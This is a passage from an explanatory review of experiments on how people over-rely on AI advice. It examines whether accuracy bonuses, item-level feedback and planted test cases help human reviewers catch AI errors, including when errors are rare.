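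The benefit of seeing the AI's evidence may not be very robust. It was one of nine comparisons with unaided workers, and its p-value of 0.023 is not significant after a standard correction for nine tests. In a later round, when workers from the same pool had more practice, seeing the evidence no longer made a clear difference. These workers were right on 74.1% of the sentences without help, but seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. The results therefore support hiding the AI's verdict more strongly than showing its evidence.

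To test a bonus, Jain and colleagues offered workers an extra payment equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. Accuracy on the 280 sentences changed little, going from 67.3% to 68.9% for workers with no AI help and from 73.3% to 72.4% for those who saw the evidence. Workers who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict also did slightly worse with the bonus. All these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The bonus also made workers slower, so they were trying harder or at least taking more care.

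Workers with no AI help improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI had got wrong. They never saw the AI's answers, so this can't show that they became better at resisting them. These sentences were also harder for people, and extra effort may have helped. The improvement is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Workers who saw the AI's verdict got no such benefit. When the AI was wrong and there was no bonus, seeing its evidence, reasoning and verdict roughly halved the odds of a right answer compared with having no AI help. When both groups had the bonus, it cut the odds by about two thirds. The gap seems to have grown because the bonus helped people working alone but not those who had seen the AI's wrong conclusion. The two groups with AI help did their bonus session a week after the others, so timing could explain some of the difference.

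### Paying for each right answer

The film-question experiments give the best evidence that a bonus can raise accuracy when AI advice is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues tested the 10-cent stakes in three experiments, each with more than 800 people. Among participants with access to the chatbot, the stakes raised the share of right answers by five to seven percentage points in each experiment. In the third, the advice appeared automatically, so participants could improve only by rejecting advice they had already seen.

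But the chatbot was almost always wrong in these experiments, so anything that made people distrust it would have raised their accuracy. The results therefore can't show whether the money made people better at telling right advice from wrong. The money also barely affected people's confidence in the one experiment that measured it. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 with money at stake and 75.9 without. People with the same stakes but no chatbot rated theirs at 37.7, although they were right about twice as often.

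Bonuses can also make people rely on AI more. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices with help from an algorithm. Some received fixed pay, some earned more for better estimates, and some competed with others for a prize. Both kinds of performance pay led people to spend longer on the task and rely more on the algorithm. An earlier abstract of the study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, contrasts this with experiments by Arkes and colleagues in 1986 and by Ashton in 1990, where pay seemed to encourage unproductive effort when people could have relied on the algorithm.

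The accept-or-solve model doesn't predict that higher pay will increase reliance, because accepting advice takes no effort in the model. In practice, people may have to think about advice to use it, particularly if it is a number they combine with their own estimate. A bonus could then make them take good advice more seriously. This would help where people trust an algorithm too little, but could increase overreliance where they trust it too much.

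Bonuses work best if people know when the AI is likely to be wrong, and people often adjust too little after seeing how well it performs. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI's attempts to draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid real money to use the AI on further diagrams, which paid 50 cents for each success. If they expected the same success rate and cared only about the money, they should have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, but their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents.

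The AI's chance of success had fallen enough to make it worth 20 cents less, but participants lowered their bids by only 6 cents. They had to write the AI's instructions themselves, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own ability or the effort involved. The bids did not clearly depend on whether the errors had come on simple or complex diagrams. People who form only a general impression of an AI's quality will struggle to check the right cases, even when they have good reason to check.

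### Which kind of bonus works best?

| What earns the bonus | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each right answer | Mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at 50 cents than at 1 cent |
| Each right answer, with a penalty for wrong ones | Film questions (Marcoccia and colleagues) | More right answers, with an AI that was almost always wrong |
| Solving the task oneself | Photographs (Holstein and colleagues) | Much less acceptance, no gain in accuracy |
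| Solving it oneself when the AI is unsure | Photographs (Holstein and colleagues) | Less acceptance, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Getting at least 80% right | Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | No clear change in overall accuracy |

Bonuses for each right answer have the best record, but the comparison is unfair because the tasks differed as much as the bonuses did, and mazes are unusually easy to check. Shaw and Nave also paid for right answers in one chatbot experiment, but they combined the money with immediate feedback, so the effect of the money alone is unclear. There are still reasons to expect some bonus designs to work better than others.

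A bonus for each right answer gives everyone a reason to improve, but a bonus for reaching a threshold score mainly motivates people who are close to it. Suppose workers rate 30 sentences and must get 24 right to earn a bonus. A worker with a 70% chance of being right on each sentence has about a 16% chance of earning it. Improving to 75% raises that to 35%, which may be well worth the effort. A worker who improves from 55% to 60% raises their chance of a bonus only from 0.4% to 1.7%, so they have almost no financial reason to try, although their work needs the improvement more.

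Thresholds also reward luck when people do only a few tasks. With six ratings, the minimum in the fact-checking experiment, a worker who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of scoring at least 80%.

A bonus for the best performers has a similar problem, because people who don't expect to come near the top have little to gain. If most people accept the AI's answers, their scores will be similar, so someone who wants to beat them has to disagree with the AI somewhere. That could encourage people to reject good advice, although the competitive pay that Greiner and colleagues tested increased reliance. In an experiment with 2,784 reviewers, a bonus for the top 10% had no detectable effect.

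A targeted bonus avoids paying people to redo work that the AI already does well. But it depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors, and it gives people no extra reason to look for mistakes that the AI makes confidently. In the fact-checking study, the 280 sentences with the lowest AI confidence made up 15% of the set and contained about 111 of the AI's 236 errors. A bonus limited to those sentences would have covered fewer than half the errors.

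Employers also need to know which answers are right before they can pay accuracy bonuses. In the experiments, researchers already had the correct answers, but in ordinary work somebody has to establish them, which may cost more than the bonus. Employers can limit this cost by auditing only a sample of the work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) develops a payment scheme that uses such audits and shows that it can keep people making some effort however accurate the AI becomes.

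### When trying harder doesn't help

A bonus can make people spend longer looking for an error, but they also need to be able to recognise it. Someone with no pharmacy training could study a prescription for an hour and still not notice that two of the drugs are dangerous together. Holstein and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues in which performance pay improved online work only on tasks where more effort led to better results.

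In the accept-or-solve model, checking an answer was worth nearly 1 cent to the worker when they could find 80% of the AI's errors. If they can find only 5%, checking is worth about 0.06 cents. Making the stakes ten times higher raises this to about 0.75 cents, which is still less than the more skilled worker gained at the original stakes. Even if the extra money persuades the less skilled worker to check every answer, their accuracy rises only from the AI's 70% to about 71%.

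Skill can improve accuracy more than a bonus does. In the fact-checking study, unaided workers with more practice were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3% in the earlier round. The bonus had raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, if it had any effect. Jain and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to have more practice, so some of the difference between rounds may come from which workers took part.

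Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the errors in that study. On sentences the AI got wrong, workers with a bonus and no AI help were correct about two thirds of the time. Workers with the same bonus who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse. They came from the same pool and could also search the web, so many could probably have found the right answer alone. This looks more like the strong form of automation bias, in which people have the evidence in front of them and still follow the machine. More money didn't correct it, but workers who saw the AI's evidence without its conclusion did about as well on these sentences as people with no AI help.

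## Does immediate feedback help people reject wrong AI answers?

Item-level feedback shows people when they have missed an error, while a bonus only gives them a reason to look for one. In the accept-or-solve model, this feedback can lead people to accept less advice if they had overrated the AI, or more if they had overrated themselves.

Shaw and Nave gave people both feedback and pay in the last of their three chatbot experiments, and the share of wrong answers that people rejected doubled. Experiments that vary feedback alone have had more mixed results. People learn to adjust their trust in an AI based on whether it has been right, but they don't necessarily get better at spotting a particular mistake.

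### Cognitive surrender

Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose treating AI as a third system, which can support or replace the other two. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

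Shaw and Nave took their puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave used reworded versions so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

In Study 1, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them alone and 238 with the option of asking ChatGPT about any puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half the puzzles. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to give the right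 answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, including puzzles on which they didn't open it.

Shaw and Nave count every wrong chatbot answer that people followed as surrender. This probably overstates how often people stopped thinking, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, while people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. If those who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as people working alone, the chatbot caused only about a third of the errors they made by following it. The rest would count as overreliance under the traditional view but not under the stricter one.

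In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and let 257 others take as long as they liked. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the one puzzle that each person attempted without the chatbot. Compared with these scores, people who opened the chatbot at least twice did much better when it was right (71.3% with the time limit and 80.0% without) and much worse when it was wrong (12.1% and 20.4%).

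A right answer from the chatbot therefore more than made up for the lack of time. But the time limit did not clearly make people more willing to follow wrong answers. They followed 72.3% of them with the limit and 74.6% without it, so lack of time can't be the main reason for overreliance here.

### Adding pay and feedback

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 450 online participants to two groups. One received no bonus or feedback. The other earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Everyone again solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

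| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right chatbot answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong chatbot answers overridden | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The follow and override rates cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot. Both rose, meaning that people more often accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more of the right answers too.

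Even so, people who received pay and feedback followed well over half of the wrong answers they consulted. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy still depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. They were right on 84.8% of puzzles when it was right and 40.6% when it was wrong. That gap of about 44 percentage points was only slightly smaller than the gap of about 50 points without pay and feedback (77.2% and 26.8%).

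### How much of the gain came from resisting the chatbot?

Accuracy rose most, by about 22 points, on the puzzle that people solved without the chatbot. Better judgement about AI advice can't explain that rise, because people had no advice on that puzzle. Much of the improvement probably came from people trying harder in general.

Feedback may also have taught participants about the puzzles. Someone who gives the obvious answer to the first puzzle and learns that it is wrong has good reason to distrust the obvious answer to the next one. The chatbot's wrong answers were always the obvious ones, so this lesson would help people catch its errors even if they learned nothing about the chatbot. Mistakes in ordinary work rarely follow such a consistent pattern.

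Pay and feedback did not reduce the harm from a wrong chatbot. People were about 12 points less accurate with a wrong chatbot than with none when they got neither pay nor feedback, and about 19 points less accurate when they got both. The increase could be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. But it resembles the fact-checking result, where a bonus seemed to help people working alone more than people who had seen the AI's wrong verdict.

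With pay and feedback, the chatbot also stopped improving people's overall accuracy. Without pay and feedback, people got 49.6% right when the chatbot was available and 42.4% when it wasn't. With them, people got 63.3% right when it was available and 64.2% when it wasn't. This makes sense because an AI that is right about half the time can help people who do worse than that but is less helpful to people who do better.

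Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately, so we can't tell from their experiment which one helped. Pay may have contributed to the improvement, since stakes of 10 cents raised accuracy by five to seven points without any feedback in the film-question experiments. Separating the two effects would take four groups: one with neither pay nor feedback, one with only pay, one with only feedback, and one with both.

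The chatbot's high error rate also made it unusually easy for people to learn that it was unreliable. A person who asked about three puzzles had about an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If the chatbot had been wrong only 2% of the time, that chance would have been about 6%, so most people would have had no errors to learn from.

### Confidence and trust

Having the chatbot made people more confident, although about half its answers were wrong. In Study 1, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, and those working alone at 65.3%. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident.

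Study 3 measured confidence after each puzzle, before any feedback on it. Confidence averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it wasn't, and people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Pay and feedback led people to reject more wrong answers but did not reliably change how confident they were in the answers they gave. Still, each extra ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

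Across the three studies, people whose self-reported trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about four times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. People who did better on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were more likely to correct wrong answers.

These results suggest that mistaken trust matters as well as effort, but they are only correlations. Shaw and Nave also measured trust after the puzzles, so people's experience with the chatbot could have affected how much trust they reported. Someone who had just relied on it six times might well report trusting AI, even if they hadn't trusted it beforehand.

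### Feedback without extra pay

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback by itself. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI and could change their answers. The researchers chose which answer the AI argued for and told it to be as persuasive as possible.

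In the third experiment, which had 420 students, the AI argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or on none of them. Some participants saw the correct answer after each question and others did not. The fifth question was one that the participant had originally answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The AI always argued for the wrong answer to this question. Among those who had full conversations with the AI, the share who gave up their right answer was:

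| The AI's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback made a difference of nearly 30 points in both rows, which would be unlikely to arise by chance with roughly 50 people in each group. Without feedback, the AI's record had no clear effect. Feedback made people much better at resisting an AI that had always been wrong, but much worse at resisting one that had always been right.

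The two effects almost exactly cancel. Averaged over the two records, the AI talked 44% of people out of a right answer when they had feedback and 43% when they did not. Feedback changed how much people trusted the AI, but did not make them better at recognising that this particular argument was wrong. Adjusting trust this way is usually sensible, since an AI that has been right four times out of four is more likely to be right the fifth time. But it means feedback can make people more likely to accept a good AI's occasional errors.

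Other participants, who saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer, showed a similar but weaker pattern. With feedback, hints from an AI that had always been right misled 25% of them, compared with 6% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can therefore learn whether to trust a source without talking to it, although the conversations were much more persuasive overall.

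Feedback seems to protect people less when they know little about the question. In the first two experiments, participants had very low confidence in their answer to the final question, and the AI argued against that answer whether it was right or wrong. When the AI had been wrong on all four earlier questions, it still persuaded 61% of participants with feedback and 89% of those without. When it had been right on two of the four, it persuaded 80% with feedback and 88% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The second case is closer to Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which was also wrong about half the time.

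The first two experiments took place at different times, so comparisons between them are less reliable than those within the third. But the results on low-confidence questions fit the idea that feedback works best when people have knowledge of their own to use instead. People who learn that the AI is unreliable have a reason to distrust its answer, but they may still not know the right one.

People without feedback still resisted some bad arguments. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting a false claim did not make them more suspicious of the AI's next one. Without confirmation that they had been right to disagree, they may have had little reason to lower their opinion of the AI.

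These experiments probably exaggerate how easily AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers told the AI to argue for false answers as effectively as it could. The records of four right or four wrong answers were also extreme. But the third experiment randomly assigned feedback and gave no group a bonus for accuracy, so it shows the effect of feedback much more clearly than Shaw and Nave's third study.

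### When outcomes depend on luck

People learn most easily from feedback when an answer is definitely right or wrong. A forecast can be good even if the event turns out the other way, as when someone correctly says that rain is unlikely and it rains. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) found that immediate feedback made people worse at forecasts of this kind.

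In one study, 1,156 online workers estimated the chance that criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial, and another 732 estimated the chance that borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases, choosing a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Most also saw an algorithm's estimate. In one condition, participants learned the actual outcome after each forecast.

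All participants earned money for accurate forecasts, so feedback was the only difference between this condition and the one with the algorithm's estimate alone. Green and Chen scored each forecast as

score = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a completely wrong one scores 0.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
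|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with the algorithm | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People with the algorithm and feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Feedback removed nearly all of the algorithm's benefit in the task about defendants and about half of it in the task about loans. The differences in score were small but statistically significant in both tasks.

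Green and Chen found a likely reason. After the first case, people started giving more extreme forecasts to match the feedback, which showed only whether the event had happened. They chose 0% nearly twice as often as before for defendants and nearly three times as often for loans.

The scoring rule shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of being arrested or missing court. A forecast of 30% scores 0.91 if neither happens and 0.51 if either does, for an average of 0.79. A forecast of 0% scores 1 if neither happens and 0 if either does, for an average of 0.70. The 0% forecast is worse on average, but it scores higher 70% of the time, so feedback on a single case usually makes it look better.

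People who got feedback also didn't rely more on the algorithm when its forecasts were more accurate. They relied on it slightly less in those cases when judging defendants, and there was no clear relationship for loans. Feedback also seemed to increase racial bias. People with feedback rated black defendants 1.3 points riskier than the algorithm did and white defendants 2.8 points less risky, a gap of 4.1 points. The gap was 2.3 points among people who saw the algorithm without feedback.

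The participants were not judges or loan officers, who might be less likely to treat a single outcome as proof that a forecast was right. Green and Chen also point out that immediate feedback wouldn't be available in real bail or lending decisions. An employer could reduce the problem by reporting results over many cases, such as how often defendants rated at 30% missed court. Staff could then see whether their probabilities were too high or too low, which a single outcome can't show.

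### Learning about yourself and learning about the AI

People can't always judge how good an AI is from feedback on their own answers. If they copied its answer and were wrong, or rejected it and were right, they know the AI was wrong. If they rejected its answer and were wrong, the AI must have been right if there were only two options, but with more options it could have made a different mistake. If they never asked the AI, they learn nothing about it.

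In the accept-or-solve model, whether people accept advice depends on the AI's accuracy and their own. Jones and colleagues' participants could learn about both, because they saw the correct answer and knew which answer the AI had argued for. Shaw and Nave told people only whether their own answer was right, so people who ignored the chatbot learned mainly about their own accuracy and the puzzles.

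When people get no feedback, they may judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. An AI gave its prediction each time, and people could then change theirs. Most people felt confident about the first 20 cases, though they were sometimes wrong.

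Lu and Yin created three versions of the AI, which agreed with most people's answers on 40%, 70% or 100% of an initial set of cases. All three were right on exactly 70% of these cases, but people thought the versions that agreed with them more often were more accurate. On ten harder cases, where all three versions gave the same advice, people followed the AI more if it had agreed with them more often before, whether its advice was right or wrong.

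An AI that shares a person's mistakes can therefore seem more reliable than one that could correct them. Judging the AI by how often it agreed with them may also help explain why participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment learned so little without feedback. The AI agreed with each person on exactly two of the first four questions, however accurate it was, so participants couldn't infer its accuracy from how often it agreed with them.

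In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the AI's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. Participants never learned which answers had been right, but their reliance then depended mainly on the AI's accuracy and no longer clearly on how often it had agreed with them, which is a misleading guide.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. The effect of the stated accuracy could change once people had seen how well the model did. A high advertised accuracy may therefore not be enough to keep people's trust if they see the AI perform badly.

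People still can't tell which answers to reject if they know only an AI's overall accuracy. Someone who learns that an AI is right 80% of the time may trust it a little less on every case, and so reject some good advice along with the bad. A breakdown by type of case would be more useful. If software gets 98% of adult doses and 80% of children's doses right, a pharmacist who knew both figures could rely on it more sensibly than one who knew only the average.

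Collecting that kind of record is difficult in many jobs. Lu and Yin give the example of university admissions, where it takes years to find out how an accepted student did, and nobody finds out how a rejected one would have done. Jones and colleagues point out that the outcome of a job application or business decision also depends on many things besides the AI's advice. Employers can supply some feedback themselves by planting errors in tasks whose answers they already know.

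### Can seeing errors make people reject good advice?

A common objection to showing people an AI's mistakes is that they may overreact. Shaw and Nave cite *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they would do better to keep using it.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a worker is right 75% of the time. The worker has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one error in the AI's first five answers. If that error makes them stop using the AI, they will accept no more of its wrong answers, but their error rate will rise from 10% to 25%.

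People don't start out averse to algorithms in general. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, because people may begin with high expectations of an algorithm and then lose trust when they see it fail.

Jones and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment that compared an AI with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. On the first question where the adviser disagreed with them, 83% of people gave in to the AI and 50% to a human. By the fifth question, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, while one that had been wrong on two of the first four questions persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

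Mistakes therefore seem to have reduced trust in the AI much more than trust in human advisers. But the experiment doesn't show that people lost too much trust in the AI. They trusted it more to begin with, and even with its errors it was at least as persuasive as a human with the same record. Some loss of trust was also reasonable, since an adviser who is right half the time on questions with two options is no better than a coin flip.

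People in Shaw and Nave's third study showed no sign of overreacting either. Those who received feedback saw the chatbot make many mistakes, yet they followed more of its right answers than those who received no feedback. The puzzles may have made this easier, because anyone who solved one could tell whether the chatbot was right.

People making forecasts in Green and Chen's study had no such check, and the feedback did lead them to reject advice that would have helped them. When the forecasts were about defendants, 42.9% of people gave the same forecast as the algorithm on the first case. After they had seen one outcome, this fell to an average of 26.4% over the remaining 39 cases. The algorithm was more accurate than they were, and across conditions people scored better the more often they matched it. They may have matched it less often because they were copying the all-or-nothing form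 of the feedback, rather than because they had lost trust in the algorithm.

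## Do the remedies still work when the AI is rarely wrong?

In most of the experiments, the AI was wrong at least a fifth of the time. The AI tools that people use at work may be wrong far less often, which would give reviewers little practice at finding errors and little reason to look for them. Also, in most jobs, nobody learns the right answer soon enough to tell reviewers what they missed.

The table shows how quickly errors become rare. The last column uses the worker from the accept-or-solve model, who earns 6 cents more for a right answer than a wrong one and finds 80% of the AI's errors when they check.

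| AI error rate | Average number of cases per error | Cases needed for a 95% chance of meeting an error | Most that a check is worth to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 0.33 cents |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 0.033 cents |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.003 cents |

A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would meet an error about every two working days if the AI were wrong 1% of the time, and about every four weeks if it were wrong 0.1% of the time. At the lower rate, a reviewer who caught only a fifth of the errors would catch one about every 20 weeks, and could easily conclude that the AI never makes mistakes.

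Each missed error still costs the employer as much, but the worker's incentive to check falls tenfold from one row to the next. An ordinary accuracy bonus does little to offset this, because a worker who accepts everything from an AI that is right 99.9% of the time already earns nearly all of the bonus.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop making an effort. The paper's model resembles the accept-or-solve model, except that solving a case always gives the right decision. Suppose a right decision is worth $1 and solving a case costs 10 cents. If the AI has a 15% chance of error, accepting its answer is worth 85 cents on average and solving the case is worth 90, so the person solves it and is always right. If a better AI has only an 8% chance of error, accepting its answer is worth 92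 cents. The person stops solving cases, and their accuracy falls from 100% to 92%. Further improvements in the AI raise accuracy again.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The right answers were known because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths. Recruiters worked with no AI, an AI that was right 75% of the time, one that was right 85% of the time, or one that was always right. Their instructions described how accurate their AI was.

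All recruiters received an hourly wage and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They judged four applications alone, then eight more with their AI if they had one. They learned whether they were right after each of these 12. The results below come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figure for each AI group is the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's AI.

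| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score from 1 to 10, including confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% accurate one. But they took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the gap arose mainly because the less accurate AI made people spend more time. Recruiters did not clearly differ in how often they clicked to open parts of an application.

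The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is much less convincing. The one-point difference in right decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference on the ten-point score was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

Collins points out in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed it. Their own judgement lowered accuracy by about 11 points. In the model, effort guarantees the right decision, but recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. More effort could help recruiters with the better AI only if they used it to find the AI's mistakes.

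The averages imply that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed about 78% of its right advice and rejected about half of its wrong advice, while those with the 75% accurate AI followed about 69% of its right advice and rejected about 95% of its wrong advice. It would be surprising if people who found the task so difficult rejected that much of the wrong advice, which is another reason to be careful with the comparison.

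The instructions also differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read "well" and "some". Collins suspected that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would not replicate, but was more optimistic about the difference in time, and called for a replication with different wording. The feedback experiment by Jones and colleagues supports part of Dell'Acqua's argument, because people who had seen an AI answer correctly four times were more likely to accept its next error. But it didn't test whether a less accurate AI leads to better decisions overall.

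### Why people miss rare targets

Even the better of the two imperfect AIs was wrong on 15% of applications. Research on visual search covers targets that are much rarer, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour on a scan. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an early experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

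The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs found that players of a phone game about airport security were especially likely to miss extremely rare items. The data covered about 200 million searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of breast screening, where about 0.5% of scans show cancer but one particular sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05%. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and makes 20 equally common kinds of mistake, a reviewer will see each kind once in 2,000 cases on average.

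Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not clearly change. They seem to need more evidence before they report a target, which is partly reasonable when targets are unlikely. Lapses of attention may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to such lapses.

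Reviewing AI output differs from searching a picture because the reviewer has an answer to check and may have to reason about it. But a reviewer who almost always concludes the answer is fine could well develop the same habit.

### Feedback on rare errors

Immediate feedback can make the low-prevalence effect worse. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift towards answering "nothing there" was about one standard deviation larger in experiments with feedback after every search than in those without it (95% CI 0.08 to 1.86). If only 1% of searches contain a target, a person who keeps answering "nothing there" sees that they were right 99% of the time, so they learn mainly that targets are rare.

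That estimate compares different experiments, and small studies may have exaggerated the overall effect. But Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and Wolfe that varied feedback directly. People watched for hazards on the road, and the low-prevalence effect appeared only when they received feedback. Item-level feedback may therefore be most useful with an AI that is often wrong, like Shaw and Nave's chatbot, and could make people miss more errors when the AI is rarely wrong.

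Most reviewers couldn't get such feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people checking identity cards, notes that a human screener wouldn't be needed if someone already knew the right answer. The little feedback screeners do get is one-sided. *You shall not pass* explains that they may never learn that they accepted a fake card, but they find out that they rejected a genuine one when its owner produces other proof.

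The same could happen to the pharmacist. If they wrongly stop a prescription, the doctor may phone to complain, but if they approve a dangerous one, the patient may fall ill elsewhere without anyone tracing the cause. Over time, they would learn to stop fewer prescriptions, whether or not they had been stopping too many.

### Short bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find a larger share of the rare targets. In that method, short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback came between longer periods with rare targets and no feedback. The bursts also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

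Feedback probably helps here because the burst makes people think targets are more common than they are. Without feedback in the longer periods, nothing corrects that impression.

Wolfe and colleagues later tested the idea on newly trained airport screeners, who looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rayed bags. Dangerous items were rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were better at finding them in that set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, when they were rare again. One further set of bags isn't enough to show whether the improvement would last through a working week.

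*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared giving people test cases in a single burst with spreading them throughout the work. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another part of the session, they did the same task with 50 extra displays that came with feedback. Some students saw the extra displays in a single burst, and half of these displays contained a T. Other students saw them scattered among the ordinary displays, and all of them contained a T. Both methods helped students find more Ts in the ordinary displays, by about the same amount.

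In later experiments, students looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When all the planted letters were Ts, students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os, and the reverse was true when all were Os. When 80% of the planted letters were of one kind, students improved more at finding that kind. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen more often in planted displays.

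The fourth experiment tested whether feedback on the planted displays mattered. Across the groups with and without feedback, students found 78.9% of the instances of the more frequently planted letter when the session included planted displays and 70.5% when it didn't. This improvement was not clearly larger with feedback, so much of it probably came from seeing more targets. Feedback still seemed useful for the less frequently planted letter, because planted displays helped students find it more often only when they received feedback.

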